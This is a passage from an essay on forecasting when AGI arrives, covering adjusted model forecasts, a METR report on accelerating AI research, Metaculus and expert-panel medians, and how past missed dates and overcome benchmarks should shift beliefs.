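The AI Futures Project's forecasters adjust their model's results by hand to account for obstacles it omits. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, reduced the probability of an Automated Coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. Sceptics would make a much larger adjustment, but the project at least shows how large its own is. Its dates also assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without any deliberate slowdown.

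The forecast dates moved again in November. METR had examined internal data at Anthropic from August to October, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) summarises its findings. Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had no confidence in that conclusion. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful.

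Some forecasters had expected a much smaller speed-up. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Within a week of the report, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. That milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Mowshowitz put the chance of a 2027 arrival somewhat below 50% in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

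Benson-Tilsen had explained in advance why such evidence wouldn't persuade him. It hardly matters that the companies work three times as fast if they aren't working on the missing ideas. METR's report should persuade people who already think present research leads to AGI, but it gives others little reason to change their minds. Its measure also covers only tasks that are easy to check, so it can't show whether the speedup extends to the kind of judgement found lacking in METR's other tests.

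### Panels and crowds

Expert panels and forecasting websites leave each person to weigh the obstacles privately. Their dates differ partly because they ask about different things:

| Forecast | What has to exist | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Automated AI researchers that a company would prefer to the best human team | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
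| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system that passes a set of language, mathematics and video game tests | August 2028 (median) |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A system that passes harder tests, including a physical assembly task | October 2032 (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median, if before 2100) |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |

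The last two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which reports a survey from April and May. The condition "if before 2100" makes the median dates earlier than they would be without it. The expert panel's median chance that AGI would arrive by 2100 was 80%. If half of that falls before 2050, the chance of AGI by 2050 is about 40%, so the unconditional median is later, though multiplying one group median by another is only approximate. The definition is also strict enough that a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers and programmers but was a mediocre therapist wouldn't count. AGI counts as having arrived when most of the panel agree that it has, so disagreement about whether a machine truly understands could delay the date even if its work was excellent.

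A single median doesn't show how far the panel's members disagree about missing ideas, or why. The Forecasting Research Institute had examined forecasters' reasons in a smaller study in 2023, which paired 11 people who were worried about AI catastrophe with 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. Both groups expected AI to surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried group. Some sceptics thought that a "long tail" of tasks would still require people. They also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps, which would apply equally to Larson's argument that AGI is distant.

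The Metaculus forecast date for weakly general AI has moved later even as models have improved. In August 2025 the date was April 2027, and by July 2026 it was August 2028. The date moved back 16 months over a period of 11 months, so the expected wait rose only from 20 months to 25.

Metaculus doesn't require people to explain their forecasts, so the cause of the other five months is uncertain. The delay is probably due more to companies having little reason to attempt some of the required tasks than to the discovery of a new obstacle. A team in the 2022 tournament pointed out that companies had little reason to attempt *Montezuma's Revenge*. The conversation test is modelled on the Loebner Prize, which held its last contest in 2019.

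Forecasters can allow for unknown obstacles by giving some probability to much later dates. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but his median was 2030, and he put more than 10% on dates after 2050. Newspapers tend to report the earliest of these years, although he thought it more likely than not that AI would reach that level later.

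### Fallen barriers and missed dates

Both sides appeal to history. People who expect AGI soon point to translation, working out what pronouns refer to, and other tasks that critics thought would need a new idea. Those who expect it later point to the many promised dates for AGI that have already passed.

The number of missed dates is less informative than it looks, because until AGI exists, every forecast whose date has passed is wrong, even if AGI is a month away. Claims that machines will never do something can likewise be refuted but never confirmed, so the record of either kind of prediction can contain only failures and undecided cases.

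Selection bias makes both records less reliable. Researchers tend to build tests that current systems fail but might soon pass, because a test on which every system scores zero for ten years can't be used to compare them. The obstacles overcome so far were therefore probably easier than average. Nobody can announce that an obstacle such as continual learning has been overcome if there is no agreed test for it. People also remember the boldest predicted dates, and cautious researchers often gave none.

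Forecasts that can miss in either direction are more useful. Using data up to April 2026, one group of researchers predicted how hard a task models could do without writing out their reasoning. They expected a time horizon of more than seven minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts Astra's at probably 15 to 40 minutes, though Astra did so well that the tests could barely measure it. *AI 2027*, by contrast, predicted faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. Extending trends has produced some dates that were too late and others that were too early, but these errors were small compared with those of critics who thought a barrier would last indefinitely.

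Critics reply that each barrier AI has overcome was only a proxy for the ability they cared about, and this is often true. Benson-Tilsen calls the point a "missing update": when a model does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people should become more impressed with the model, but they should also conclude that the task required less intelligence than they thought.

How far to go in each direction depends on what people believed beforehand. Suppose a critic gives present methods a 20% chance of producing common sense. She thinks that a system with common sense would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and one without it 10% of the time. If a system passes, Bayes' theorem raises her 20% to

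0.2 × 0.9 ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 69%.

If she decides after the result that a system without common sense had a 60% chance of passing, the figure is only 27%. She may be right about the test. But if she makes this correction every time, she will learn little from any test. She will also have shown that she can't tell in advance which tasks need the missing ability, which weakens her next claim that a task needs it.

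Overcoming one obstacle also doesn't show that no others remain. In his earlier essay, Benson-Tilsen objects to the idea that AGI must be near once nobody can see what is blocking it. He compares this to a bridge, which doesn't hold weight merely because nothing prevents it from doing so. He also warns against mistaking a weak version of an ability for the full one. For example, AlphaZero's games against itself were a very limited form of play compared with a child's. A paper that claims to have achieved continual learning could likewise have achieved only a limited form of it.

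Critics could avoid most of this dispute by saying beforehand what would count as solving each problem. For continual learning, the standard might be a system that starts an unfamiliar office job and, after three months without further training from its developer, does the work as well as a competent person who started on the same day.
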